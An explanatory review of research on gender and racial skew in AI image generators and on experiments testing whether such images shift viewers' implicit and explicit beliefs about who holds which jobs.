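# How AI-generated images can shape beliefs about who belongs in which roles, and how such images circulate online

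## What image generators depict and how viewers' bias is measured

Text-to-image generators are AI systems that make a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Examples include Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, Google's Gemini image models and the image tool inside ChatGPT. A prompt such as "a photo of a software developer" doesn't specify gender, race or age, so the generator has to fill them in. Researchers have spent several years counting who appears in these images, and for many jobs they find a narrower mix of people than in the real workforce.

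Suppose the owner of a small web agency asks an image generator for a picture of a software developer, gets four pictures of young men, and posts one on a social network. The network's ranking system might show the post to ten people or ten thousand, and only some of them will look at it before scrolling on. Those who look may come away with a slightly different idea of who writes software, or with no change at all. If one of them later sits on a hiring panel, that idea may or may not affect the choice between two candidates.

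An AI-generated image reaches people through a chain of steps: it is generated, selected and posted, ranked, and viewed, and it may then affect beliefs and decisions. Each step needs its own evidence, because a strong result at one is weak evidence about the next. Counting what a generator produces measures only the first step. Laboratory experiments on belief ensure that participants see the images, whereas people using a social feed may never see them. There is a small literature on selection. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* combines a 2024 field study of 1,110 images from ChatGPT, Midjourney and Canva with five experiments on 2,994 US adults. People made fewer biased choices when fewer of the available images were stereotypical, but awareness of the problem did not by itself stop them from choosing harmless stereotypes.

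### Counting who appears

Generation is the easiest link to study because anyone with a graphics card can produce thousands of images and count who appears in them. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) studied the output of Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available generator, before running survey experiments on viewers. They generated 320,000 pictures, 10,000 for each of 32 professions, and used their own classifier to sort the faces by perceived race and gender. Their main results cover 25 of the professions. Men outnumbered women in 20 of those 25. In 16 professions, including doctor and professor, 90% of the pictures showed men.

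White was the most frequent race in 21 of the 25 professions. With six racial categories, the most frequent one can be well under half, so these professions were not necessarily depicted as mostly White. Cleaner and security guard were among the four exceptions, and both were depicted as mostly Black.

Sim, Brigham and colleagues, in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (2025), tested the same generator in spring 2024 to get material for their experiments on viewers. They asked for 100 faces in each of 12 occupations, without naming a gender, and ran the results through Amazon's face-labelling software. It labelled 2% of the software developers as women, whereas women made up 20.3% of software developers in the US workforce. The images skewed towards women in jobs that people associate with women, with 95% of the nurses and 96% of the paralegals labelled as women.

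Both counts describe an older model, and newer versions are not reliably better. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compared four generations of Stable Diffusion across 20 occupations and 8,000 images. The male share was 77.0% in version 1.5, 81.0% in XL and 70.1% in version 3 Medium. Programmers were between 97% and 100% male in all four.

Some of Gupta and Brown's other numbers are doubtful. They found that 40% of Stable Diffusion XL's nurses were men, while Sim and colleagues found 2% in the same model, and AlDahoul and colleagues also describe its nurses as predominantly female. The prompts differed, and so did the software that assigned gender. Gupta and Brown had one reviewer check their software's labels by hand, on only 50 images. Their headline finding that most pictures of traditionally female jobs show men may be partly due to the labelling. Their result for programmers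 is more reliable, since Sim and colleagues got nearly the same result with a different method.

There is less evidence on the commercial tools that most people now use, but it shows some change. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the image tool the company had just built into ChatGPT with its predecessor, DALL·E 3, on prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person". In pictures of one person, the male share fell from 86% to 79%, and the White share fell from 90% to 67%. The share of prompts that produced more than one gender across 20 attempts rose from 35% to 46%, so more than half still produced the same gender every time. By comparison, a generator that matched the share of men among US software developers would produce 20 men in 20 attempts only about 1% of the time.

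Midjourney also still shows mostly men in pictures of workers. Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali (2026), in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, tested 67 occupations and got a man in 82.1% of pictures when the prompt named the job. When the prompt described the job instead ("someone who helps people in hospital" for a doctor), the share dropped to 65.7%. They made only one picture per occupation and wording, so the totals are far more informative than the result for any single job. Shalevska and Kostadinovska-Stojchevska (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias and SDG Equity*, found that almost all the programmers depicted by Grok, Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek were male. They give no counts, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the Midjourney results.

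One clear exception to the male default comes from prompts that don't mention a job. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, prompted two commercial models for "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone", 400 times each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produced women 93.7% of the time. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced men 70.6% of the time, but its results varied widely with the wording, from 99.2% men for "a human being" to 72.5% women for "someone". Around 96% of the faces from each model were White.

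That last figure can't be compared with OpenAI's own 67% to show whether ChatGPT's pictures became whiter between 2025 and 2026, because the prompts and measuring software were different. Changing one word in a prompt can reverse a result, so the findings of any audit that uses a single wording may not hold for another.

Little is known about who appears in images from the newest OpenAI models. OpenAI's *System Card* (April 2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) report tests of whether safeguards stop sexual, violent and other prohibited images. Neither includes a measure of who appears in ordinary images, although OpenAI published one in 2025. The outside audits described above stop at GPT Image 1.5, so they don't cover these models either. As of late 2026, the male lean in pictures of jobs had persisted in most of the generators measured,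 with large differences between products.

### Three yardsticks for "biased"

All of these audits compare the images with a baseline, commonly the actual workforce, equal shares for each group, or the generator's training data. The choice of baseline can determine whether an audit finds bias.

Go back to the software developer, with Stable Diffusion XL showing 2% women.

- **The workforce.** Women are 20.3% of US software developers, so the generator shows about a tenth of the women it should. By this measure it exaggerates a real imbalance.
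- **Equal shares.** The target is 50%, and the generator misses it by 48 percentage points. A perfectly realistic generator would also fail here, by about 30 points.
- **The training data.** The target is the share of women among the developer pictures that the model learned from. If that share was 2%, the generator copied its material faithfully and the skew came in with the data. If it was 20%, the training process or the model itself added the skew.

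AlDahoul and colleagues made that last comparison only for people in general, so there is no figure for developers. They took 88,714 faces from LAION-5B, the collection of captioned web images behind Stable Diffusion. Men and women appeared in equal numbers in this sample, but the prompt "a photo of a person" gave 65% men. White people made up 63% of the sample and 47% of the output. The comparison is rough, because the team selected images by keywords that included "woman", "man" and "child", and such a sample may not resemble the pictures from which a model learns what "a person" looks like.

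Whether another generator, OpenAI's GPT-image-1, appears biased depends on the benchmark. Gupta and Brown asked it for 20 pictures of a programmer, and 80% showed men. That is close to men's 78% share of US computer programmers but 30 points above an equal split. With only 20 pictures, the true rate could easily be 15 points higher or lower. OpenAI does not publish its training images, so outsiders can't apply the training-data test.

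Even the workforce benchmark depends on the choice of country, year and job title. For example, "cleaner" could refer to janitors or to maids and housekeepers, and in the US women make up about 29% of the first group and about 89% of the second. Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46% and warn readers to treat it with caution.

OpenAI declined in its 2025 addendum to name a single correct balance. The public doesn't agree on one either. When Sim and colleagues made people choose, 44% wanted pictures that match the real workforce and 32.4% wanted equal numbers. Statistical measures of bias also don't settle the matter. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) collected human ratings of pictures from five generators and found that the ratings agreed only partly with the standard metrics.

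A generator can at least roughly meet the workforce standard. In *The Digital Mirror*, Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025) tested the image generators DALL·E 3 and Ideogram in March and April 2024. They grouped occupations by the share of women in the Finnish workforce and counted the women in 602 usable pictures.

| Women in the Finnish workforce | Women in Ideogram's pictures | Women in DALL·E 3's pictures |
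|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 98.3% | 46.8% |
| 60–90% | 64.8% | 8.9% |
| 40–60% | 48.4% | 3.2% |
| 10–40% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Under 10% | 7.6% | 1.8% |

Ideogram's results fell within the real range in every row. DALL·E 3 showed hardly any women, even in jobs held by about equal numbers of women and men. Both products were on the market in the same months, so a heavy male skew was avoidable with the technology of the time.

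But Ideogram's pictures still contained stereotypes that counting men and women would miss. About three quarters of its women were smiling, compared with a third of its men. Some 45% of the men had wrinkles or grey hair, compared with only 19% of the women. Part of the smiling gap reflects the jobs, since care and service work calls for more smiling, but the gap remained when the researchers looked only at occupations where women are the majority.

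Researchers call the broader problem representational harm, the harm done by depicting a group unfairly or leaving it out. It differs from the harm of denying someone a job, a loan or a service. An employer who rejects a qualified programmer because she is a woman causes the second kind of harm. An image generator that almost never depicts programmers as women doesn't deny anyone a job, but on this view it still wrongs women by leaving them out. Sim and colleagues' definition also includes the effect of unfair depictions on what people believe about a group, and so on its members' status. Because that effect is an empirical claim about viewers, an audit of images cannot establish it.

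### Asking viewers and timing them

To find out whether pictures change people, researchers need a measure of what people think, and they use two kinds.

An explicit belief is what a person says when asked. AlDahoul and colleagues, for instance, asked participants what percentage of people in a given US profession are men. Their estimates could be too high or too low because there is a correct figure. Other explicit measures have no correct figure to compare responses with. Sim and colleagues measured how far people agreed with eight statements, such as that a man is more likely than a woman to have a genius-level IQ.

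When asked about a prejudice, people may hide it or not know that they have it. Implicit bias is an automatic association between a group and a trait or role, and psychologists measure it indirectly, usually through reaction times. Scores on these indirect measures tend to correlate with self-reports, but often only weakly.

Researchers usually measure viewers' bias with the Implicit Association Test (IAT). Sim and colleagues used a version about gender and brilliance. Participants see one word at a time on a screen and sort each as fast as they can by pressing the E or I key. Some words indicate gender ("she", "him"), and others describe brilliance ("genius", "brainiac") or friendliness ("outgoing", "chatty").

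In the usual format, participants practise each kind of sorting separately, then do both together. In one part of the test, they press one key for words related to men or brilliance and another for words related to women or friendliness. In another part, the pairing is switched so that brilliance shares a key with women. The computer times every response. Someone who associates men with brilliance will respond slightly faster when the two share a key than when they don't.

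The result is a D score. In the standard scoring method it is, for each participant:

D = (average time with women and brilliance together − average time with men and brilliance together) ÷ standard deviation of that person's response times

The standard deviation measures how much one person's response times vary from word to word. Dividing by it keeps slow or erratic responders from getting large scores merely because their times are long. For example, a hypothetical participant who averages 850 milliseconds in one pairing and 800 in the other, with a standard deviation of 250, has a D score of 50 ÷ 250, or 0.20. A score of zero means no measured preference for either pairing, and a negative score means the participant links brilliance more readily with women.

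Sim and colleagues excluded any response that took more than 10 seconds. They also excluded participants who gave more than a tenth of their responses in under 300 milliseconds, a speed that suggests they were hitting keys without reading.

The D score is easy to confuse with Cohen's d, and Sim and colleagues write both with a small d. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. In their first experiment, participants who saw only pictures of objects had an average D score of .20, and those who saw counter-stereotypical pictures, with women as physicists and men as nurses, averaged .10. The standard deviation within each group was about .34, so dividing the gap of .10 by it gives the reported Cohen's d of 0.29. By convention, a Cohen's d of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. This convention does not apply to D scores,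 so it does not show that an average D score of .20 is a small bias.

An IAT of this kind also measures associations relative to each other. It sets men and brilliance against women and friendliness, so in principle a score could fall because a participant links women less with friendliness. Sim and colleagues chose the test partly because earlier work had found the same link between men and brilliance with other comparison traits, such as "funny" and "creative". The test also contains no occupations, so a participant whose D score drops after seeing women as physicists has shown a weaker link between men and genius, but might still give the same guess as before about how many physicists are women.

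## The view that skewed images teach viewers who belongs in a role

Psychologists who worry about skewed images argue that people learn who does a job largely from pictures, since hardly anyone looks up workforce statistics and most people know only a handful of software developers or surgeons. Someone who learns this way and sees mostly men in pictures of developers will come to think that most developers are men, even without being prejudiced or careless.

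*Seeing Is Believing?* (2025), an audit that compared AI pictures of medical specialists with the UK's specialist trainees, claims that people who often see one gender in a role begin to associate the role with that gender. The audit found a lack of women among the AI-generated surgeons and a lack of men among the obstetricians and gynaecologists. Students who see such pictures might conclude that those careers aren't for them. The argument for this is based on experiments about how people learn.

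### How a picture could change a belief

The simplest mechanism is learning frequencies from examples. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, argued that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. It usually works because people recall examples of common things better and faster than examples of rare ones. Someone who has met 30 nurses, 27 of them women, will mostly remember women and will correctly say that most nurses are women. But the shortcut leads to wrong answers when the examples come from a skewed source, and it doesn't include checking whether a person saw a remembered nurse in a hospital or in an AI-generated image.

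Some examples are also easier to recall for reasons unrelated to how common they are. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words are easier to recall by their first letter, and 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a successful 2016 replication with about 2,900 participants and a Cohen's d of 0.50.

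Tversky and Kahneman also read people a list of names, either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men or the reverse. People tended to think the list contained more of whichever gender was more famous. Canadian undergraduates later showed the same effect, with a Cohen's d of 0.78. When the men and women were equally famous, the students gave similar estimates for both, so the error came from memorable examples, not a general habit of overcounting men. On the learning view, a striking portrait of a male surgeon is memorable in the same way, so it raises viewers' estimates of how many surgeons are men. A picture of a person also nearly always shows an apparent gender, which a written sentence can leave out. This is one reason researchers have compared image search with text search.

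A related but disputed claim is that people base judgments on how easy recall feels rather than on how many examples they recall. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias can explain about 200 significant results in favour of that claim, and that the only registered replication did not support it. This weakens the learning view only a little, because if people count the examples that come to mind, skewed pictures will still skew the count.

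Repetition is a separate way images could teach viewers who belongs in a role. Tversky and Kahneman called the strengthening of associations by repetition "perhaps the oldest law of memory known to man". If the word "engineer" keeps appearing next to a man's face, the link between the two should get stronger even in a viewer who never thinks about percentages. This is how images would change implicit bias, but stereotyped images have so far not raised it in the experiments described in the next section.

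Trust could add to all of these effects. In Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that people learn more from a source they consider intelligent. She adds that human speakers show uncertainty through pauses and "um"s, whereas an AI system sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, report that AI judgements tend to vary less than human ones, which makes any bias in them easier for people to learn. An image generator that shows a man in 97 of 100 pictures of programmers gives a more consistent signal than the programmers a person happens to meet.

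Experiments support a role for trust, though they tested advice and not pictures of people. In Vicente and Matute's *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), volunteers sorted images of coloured dots, which they took to be tissue samples, into healthy and diseased. Some had help from a fictitious AI that made systematic errors. They kept making the same kind of error after the help ended, even though 80% of participants in one of the experiments had noticed that the AI made mistakes. People who reported more trust in automation copied more of the errors.

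That last result is a correlation, but Vicente and Matute (2026) then varied trust directly in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. They had 175 students classify 60 samples with a biased AI and then 25 samples alone. Beforehand, one group was told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was right 80% of the time, and a third nothing about its accuracy. The first two groups were told the same thing in different words, but the students who heard about errors followed fewer of the wrong suggestions and picked up less of the bias. A general warning about AI mistakes also helped in a second experiment, but in a third, people who got the warning still made more errors than people who had no AI help.

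### A worked example

Suppose a viewer learns from examples and estimates that 60% of a profession are men, based on 20 remembered cases, 12 men and 8 women. The viewer then sees six images, all of men, and counts each as one more case. The new estimate is 18 men out of 26, or 69%.

In general:

new estimate = (n × p + m × s) ÷ (n + m)

Here p is the starting estimate, n is the number of remembered cases it is based on, m is the number of images, and s is the share of the images that show men. The estimate moves m ÷ (n + m) of the way from p to s, so for a given n and m it shifts more when p and s are further apart.

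A viewer who starts at 90%, or 18 men out of 20, would move only to 92% (24 out of 26) after seeing six male images, but would drop to 69% (18 out of 26) after seeing six female images. The six images that contradict the viewer's belief shift it about nine times as far as the six that confirm it.

These numbers illustrate the logic and are not fitted to data. The weight of 20 is arbitrary, and the results depend heavily on it. If the first viewer's belief rested on 200 remembered cases, six male images would move it from 60% to just 61%. More images would partly offset the larger weight. After 100 images, 98 of them showing men, the same viewer would be at 73%.

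If people learn roughly this way, stereotyped images should most affect viewers who don't yet have a firm stereotype. Glickman and Sharot single out children as a group that may adopt an AI system's biases more readily. For the same reason, if images fail to shift people who already hold a strong stereotype, that is weak evidence against the learning view. This makes the view harder to test, because an experiment has to measure how strong its participants' stereotypes were at the start.

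The most doubtful assumption is that a viewer counts an AI-generated picture as a case at all. Six pictures from one generator are evidence about the generator, and a viewer who fully understood this would give them no weight as evidence about the workforce. The title of a talk by Teitelbaum and colleagues, listed in the University of Kent's *Social Psychology of AI Preconference Full Programme* (2026), puts the worth of an AI answer at a fifth of a survey response. If an AI image counted as a fifth of a remembered case, six male images would move the first viewer from 60% to 62% instead of 69%. Kidd's argument about perceived intelligence implies that viewers would give an AI image more weight than a remembered case.

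### From people to AI and back

Glickman and Sharot ran the most direct experiments on this view, with 1,401 participants in all. They studied a feedback loop in which people pass a small bias to an AI system, the system amplifies it, and its users pick up the larger bias.

The researchers first asked 50 people to judge whether the faces in an array of 12 were on average more sad or more happy. Each person saw 100 arrays, for half a second each. The researchers had blended each face from a sad and a happy expression, so they knew the correct answer for every array. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time, which is a small bias.

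The researchers then trained a neural network on those 5,000 judgements. The network classified 65% of new arrays as "more sad". It had almost no bias when they trained it on the correct answers instead, so the bias came from the human data and the training amplified it.

The bias grew because the human answers were noisy. Participants were right only 63% of the time, so the network often couldn't predict from the faces which answer a person would give. When it can't, it can improve its score by favouring the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training a network on random answers, 53% of them "more sad", so that the faces carried no information about the answers. That network answered "more sad" every time.

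A new group of 50 people then worked with the network that had learned from the human judgements. On each of 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change theirs. Before working with the network, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While they worked with it, 56.3% of their first answers were "more sad", rising to 61.4% by the last block of trials. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answers for the same faces, so they had learned its bias rather than copied individual answers.

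When people replaced the network in the same chain, there was no such effect. People who studied the first group's answers answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, about as often as the first group, and their answers had no significant effect on the next group.

The network's answers were more biased than people's, and participants also knew that the answers came from an AI. To separate the effects of these two differences, Glickman and Sharot tested two more groups of 50 and gave them false information about the source of the answers.

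| Actual source | What participants believed | Answers changed after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" answers over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Another person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Another person | 11.3% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

People deferred to a source roughly two to three times as often when they believed it was an AI. The effect on what they learned was less clear. Their bias grew more over the session when they believed the answers came from an AI, but the difference averaged over the whole session wasn't statistically significant. Whether the answers actually came from an AI did make a significant difference on average. So believing that a source was an AI increased its influence on people's immediate answers much more than on the lasting tendency that the learning view is about.

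Another task produced a similar result in participants who had no starting bias. In it, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, and a biased algorithm gave answers that were about 25 points too high on average. Participants' own estimates, again given before they saw the algorithm's, were 2.7 points too high on average, up from 0.6 at baseline. An accurate algorithm made people more accurate. By the researchers' measures, the two algorithms had equally strong effects, but participants reported that the accurate one had influenced them more. This implies that asking viewers whether biased pictures affect them isn't a reliable test. The accurate algorithm's effect also suggests that a generator showing a realistic mix of people could teach viewers something true.

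Glickman and Sharot describe the loop as a snowball effect, in which small errors grow into much larger ones. Helena Matute, the psychologist behind the dot-sorting experiments, told Scientific American of a similar fear, "a loop, which will be very difficult to get out of". But the face experiment completed the loop only once, and nobody trained a second network on the last group's answers to see whether the bias kept growing. With image generators, a full loop would also require people to post more skewed pictures after seeing skewed ones, and developers to train the next model on those pictures. There is some support for the first half of the loop, in which a model amplifies the skew in its training data. AlDahoul and colleagues found a larger share of men in Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" than in their sample of its training data.

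### The financial-manager experiment

Tasks with faces and dots are convenient because they have right answers, but they reveal little about people's beliefs about who belongs in a job. Glickman and Sharot therefore ran a third experiment with real output from an image generator. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 100 headshots of a financial manager. By the majority vote of 30 independent viewers, 85% showed White men, 11% White women, 3% non-White men and 1% non-White women.

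They then randomly assigned 100 participants to two groups of 50. Everyone began with 100 trials. In each trial, participants saw photographs of six real people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups (White, Asian and Black), and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. The researchers had matched the photographs for age and attractiveness.

Glickman and Sharot then told one group that it would see AI-generated pictures of financial managers and gave it a short description of Stable Diffusion. These participants saw 100 screens, each showing three of the pictures for 1.5 seconds. The researchers chose this duration to resemble scrolling on a phone, where people look at an image for 1.7 seconds on average. The control group saw fractals, which are abstract geometric patterns. Afterward, both groups repeated the choice task.

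The group that saw the AI images chose White men 32.4% of the time before seeing them and 38.2% after. The control group's rate fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The two changes differ by about 7 percentage points, with a Cohen's d of 0.46, just under the conventional medium effect size.

The pattern across the other groups also looks like learning. Asian women received 20.2% of the choices at the start but made up at most 1% of the AI images, and their share of choices fell the most, by 3.1 points. White women received 14.9% of the choices and made up 11% of the images, and their share fell by only 0.5 points. This matches the updating formula, which predicts the largest shift where the images differ most from the starting belief. Asian men are an exception, because they were also nearly absent from the images but their share hardly changed.

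This is evidence that AI-generated pictures can shift a judgement about who does a job, but it is less clear how far this supports the wider claim about online images.

The groups were small, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from 1 to 13 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to twice the reported size. If the true Cohen's d is 0.46, a repeat with 50 people per group would reach statistical significance only about 60% of the time. In *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins complains that such experiments tend to be underpowered and that under 10% of the papers Collins had read had open data. Glickman and Sharot did publish their data, and they set their sample sizes from pilot studies, so only the complaint about sample size partly applies here.

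The fractals are a bigger problem. They control for the passage of time and for practice at the task, but people who saw fractals didn't see any financial managers. A third group that saw a balanced set of AI-generated managers would have shown whether the mix of people mattered. Without it, some of the shift might come from seeing any pictures labeled "financial manager", which could bring an existing stereotype to mind. Participants who saw the managers might also have guessed the experiment's purpose, since they answered the same question before and after seeing a long run of White men, a clue the fractal group didn't have.

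It is also unclear what the choices measure. A person could pick the face most like the pictures just seen without changing any belief about how common each group is in the job. Tversky and Kahneman described this separate shortcut, in which people judge whether someone has an occupation by how well the person fits its stereotype. The experiment also shows a shift in choices more clearly than a loss of accuracy, because the task has no definite right answer. Glickman and Sharot estimate from demographic data that White men are not the correct choice, but men hold 44.3% of financial-manager jobs in the US, so choosing White men 38.2% of the time isn't obviously excessive.

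The exposure was also heavy, with participants seeing 300 pictures of one occupation in two and a half minutes. If their choices are treated as estimates in the updating formula, with a starting weight of 20 cases, the shift is what about three remembered cases would produce, or about a hundredth of a case per picture. The experiment doesn't show the effect of seeing one such picture between a holiday photo and an advert, as a person might on a social network.

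Glickman and Sharot tested one occupation and measured the effect straight after the exposure. No group saw equally skewed photographs of real people, so the experiment can't show whether AI images influence viewers more than ordinary stock photos do. Glickman and Sharot report that a follow-up with slight changes to the task replicated the result, but the main article gives no figures for it. They also say further research is needed to establish whether the effect lasts.

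### Tests by other teams

No independent team appears to have repeated the financial-manager experiment as of late 2026. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test, a set of four experiments with 782 participants. People looked at photographs of strangers and picked character traits that fitted their first impressions, then did the same for new faces with advice from what they believed was an AI. In two of the experiments the advice was a set of highlighted traits, and in the other two it was a short description written by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model.

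People began with a mild tendency to choose stereotypically male traits for men and stereotypically female traits for women. Advice that matched the stereotypes strengthened this tendency, and advice that contradicted them reversed it. In the second experiment, with 191 participants, people who got stereotypical advice ended up with a bias 46% as large as the one in the advice, while those who got the opposite advice ended up with a reversed bias 29% as large as the one in theirs.

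Allan and colleagues conclude that advice spreads less well when it challenges a stereotype. That would count against the updating model, in which evidence against a belief has the larger effect. But they measured where people ended up, not how far they moved. If the stereotypical advice is at +100 and the opposite advice is at −100, a participant who starts at +14 and moves 37.5% of the way towards the advice they see will end at +46 or −29. These endpoints match the reported figures, yet the participant moves further when the advice challenges the stereotype. The starting point and percentage were chosen to fit, so the match doesn't show that the model is right, only that the weaker result for advice that challenges the stereotype isn't evidence against it.

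A more serious limit is that the advice stayed on the screen while people chose. The experiments therefore show that people follow biased advice, not that they learn a bias and apply it later. Glickman and Sharot's face task gives better evidence of learning because it recorded answers before the advice appeared.

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison closer to the control that the financial-manager experiment lacked, although it concerns attractiveness rather than gender or race. In a simulated hiring task with 570 US adults, one group saw applicants with ordinary photographs, and the other saw the same written profiles with AI-generated faces that earlier raters had found very attractive. Both groups also judged the same 12 real candidates. The group that saw the AI faces put 72.5% of the real candidates forward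 for interview, compared with 77.4% in the group that saw only ordinary photographs.

Both groups saw faces, so simply looking at applicants can't explain the difference. But the AI faces differed from the photographs in polish, demographic mix and attractiveness, so the cause is uncertain. The participants may well have learned from the images what an applicant normally looks like, but they then judged the real people they saw next more harshly. An experiment that tests only whether viewers come to favour people who resemble the images would miss this kind of effect.

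## The view that more stereotyped images change little

The main alternative to the learning view is that viewers already hold these stereotypes, so a few more matching pictures have almost no effect on their beliefs. Most adults have seen male engineers and female nurses in films, adverts and textbooks for decades. Pictures that contradict the stereotypes are rarer, so they may affect beliefs more.

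The two views overlap, since the updating formula in the previous section also predicts that images matching a belief will barely change it. They differ on how many viewers already hold a firm stereotype. If nearly everyone does, removing stereotyped images from circulation would achieve little, and only images that contradict the stereotype would change anyone's beliefs.

Most of the evidence that stereotyped images change little comes from Sim and colleagues, who ran three experiments with 1,881 US adults. Their results got weaker from one experiment to the next.

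### A simulated image generator

Sim and colleagues told participants that they would be testing a prototype image generator. Participants picked a prompt from a drop-down list, saw four pictures, and said how many looked like real photographs. They repeated this until they had tried every prompt. The program only simulated a generator. It drew the four pictures at random from those meant for the participant's group, all of which the researchers had made beforehand with Stable Diffusion XL.

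The list had six occupations that people associate with men (architect, engineer, mathematician, physicist, scientist and software developer), six that they associate with women (flight attendant, hygienist, librarian, nurse, paralegal and receptionist), and six neutral prompts, such as books, phones and a bird. Participants who got the full list saw 48 pictures of workers.

The researchers randomly assigned people to groups that differed in the gender of the workers they saw. One group saw four men in every job associated with men and four women in every job associated with women. In a slightly milder version, three of the four pictures matched the stereotype and the fourth was picked at random. A balanced group saw two women and two men in every job, and a counter-stereotypical group saw four female physicists, four male nurses and so on. A baseline group used the same tool with only the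 neutral prompts and saw no workers.

This design fixes a weakness of Glickman and Sharot's financial-manager experiment, in which the control group saw only fractals. Here the balanced group saw the same jobs and the same number of people as the stereotypical group. The fully stereotypical and counter-stereotypical groups also saw the same number of women, 24 out of 48, so any difference between them must come from which jobs the women did.

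After the pictures, everyone took the IAT that pairs men with brilliance and then answered questions about their beliefs.

### Three studies with shrinking effects

These are the average D scores, where a higher score means a stronger link between men and brilliance:

| What participants saw | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompts only (baseline) | .20 | .15 | .14 |
| Nothing, IAT only | – | .18 | – |
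| Stereotypical, four of four | .18 | – | – |
| Stereotypical, at least three of four | .15 | – | – |
| Balanced | .22 | – | .17 |
| Counter-stereotypical | .10 | .11 | .17 |

In Study 1, with 833 participants, stereotyped images did not raise implicit bias. Both groups that saw them scored slightly below the baseline group, though neither difference was statistically significant. Together, the two groups scored 0.10 standard deviations below baseline, with a 95% interval from 0.29 below to 0.09 above. An increase of more than 0.09 standard deviations is therefore unlikely, at least straight after seeing 48 pictures.

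Balanced images made no detectable difference either. Only the counter-stereotypical images did (Cohen's d = 0.29), and that result would remain statistically significant after correcting for the four comparisons with the baseline.

Study 2, with 523 participants, repeated the counter-stereotypical condition and added a group that went straight to the IAT. This group scored about the same as the baseline group, so using the tool did not in itself seem to affect scores. People who saw counter-stereotypical images scored lower than those who saw no images (d = 0.21), but the difference was barely significant (p = .049), and they did not score significantly lower than the baseline group (d = 0.13). According to the paper's abstract, counter-stereotypical images significantly lowered bias relative to neutral images in both studies, but the tests reported for Study 2 don't support that.

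The effect disappeared in Study 3, which had 525 participants. The counter-stereotypical group showed slightly more bias than baseline (d = −0.08, where negative means more bias), and so did the balanced group.

The pictures also had no detectable effect on explicit beliefs about brilliance. In Study 1, all groups agreed to about the same extent with the eight statements about men, women and intelligence, and gave similar answers to single questions about whether genius and friendliness are more typical of men or women. None of these questions measured beliefs about how many physicists or nurses are women, which the pictures bear on most directly.

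Some participants in Study 1 retook the IAT about 10 weeks later without seeing more images. Sim and colleagues mention this retest in a footnote, leave the details to an online appendix, and draw no conclusion from it in the article about how long the effect lasts.

### Combining the three studies

Sim and colleagues don't pool their three comparisons between counter-stereotypical images and the baseline, but the calculation is short. The groups were all about the same size, so a simple average is reasonable:

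(0.29 + 0.13 − 0.08) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.113

Each of the three values has a standard error of about 0.11, so the standard error of their average is 0.11 ÷ √3, or about 0.064. The 95% interval is then:

0.113 ± 1.96 × 0.064, or about −0.01 to 0.24

The best estimate is therefore a reduction of about 0.11 standard deviations, with an interval that just includes zero. This is well under half the effect in Study 1 and equals a drop of about .04 on the IAT scale, for example from .20 to .16.

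The conclusion depends on small choices in the analysis. Using the IAT-only group as the comparison for Study 2 raises the average to 0.14, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.26, which just excludes zero. The calculation also assumes that all three studies measured the same underlying effect. Allowing the effect to vary between studies widens the interval to roughly −0.10 to 0.32.

The researchers planned for about 176 people per group, enough for a four in five chance of detecting an effect of 0.30. If the true effect is 0.11, a study of that size has only about a one in six chance of detecting it, and a reliable test would need about 1,300 people per group.

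This also weakens the claim that counter-stereotypical images work while balanced ones don't. Balanced images are halfway between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical ones, so they might have half the effect, or about 0.06. The two balanced comparisons average −0.08, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.07, which rules out a reduction half as large as the one in Study 1 but not one of 0.06.

### Who responded to the images

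Sim and colleagues also report that counter-stereotypical images worked especially well for frequent users of image generators and for older adults, but the first pattern appeared only in Study 1 and the second only in Study 2. When researchers check several subgroups in each study, a pattern that appears in one study but not the next is often due to chance.

The results for gender are similar. In Study 2, women who saw counter-stereotypical images scored .06, compared with .17 for women in the baseline group, while men's scores hardly differed between the two groups. But the difference between how women and men responded was not statistically significant in either study.

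Another experiment also suggests that age may matter. *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (2025) tested automatically generated counter-stereotypes, and older participants had lower implicit bias after seeing them. Among younger participants, bias was lowest in the control group, which saw none. The increase over the control group was clearest among younger women, although the evidence for it was weak (p = .09). Material that contradicts a stereotype may therefore not reduce bias in everyone, and may remind some people of the stereotype.

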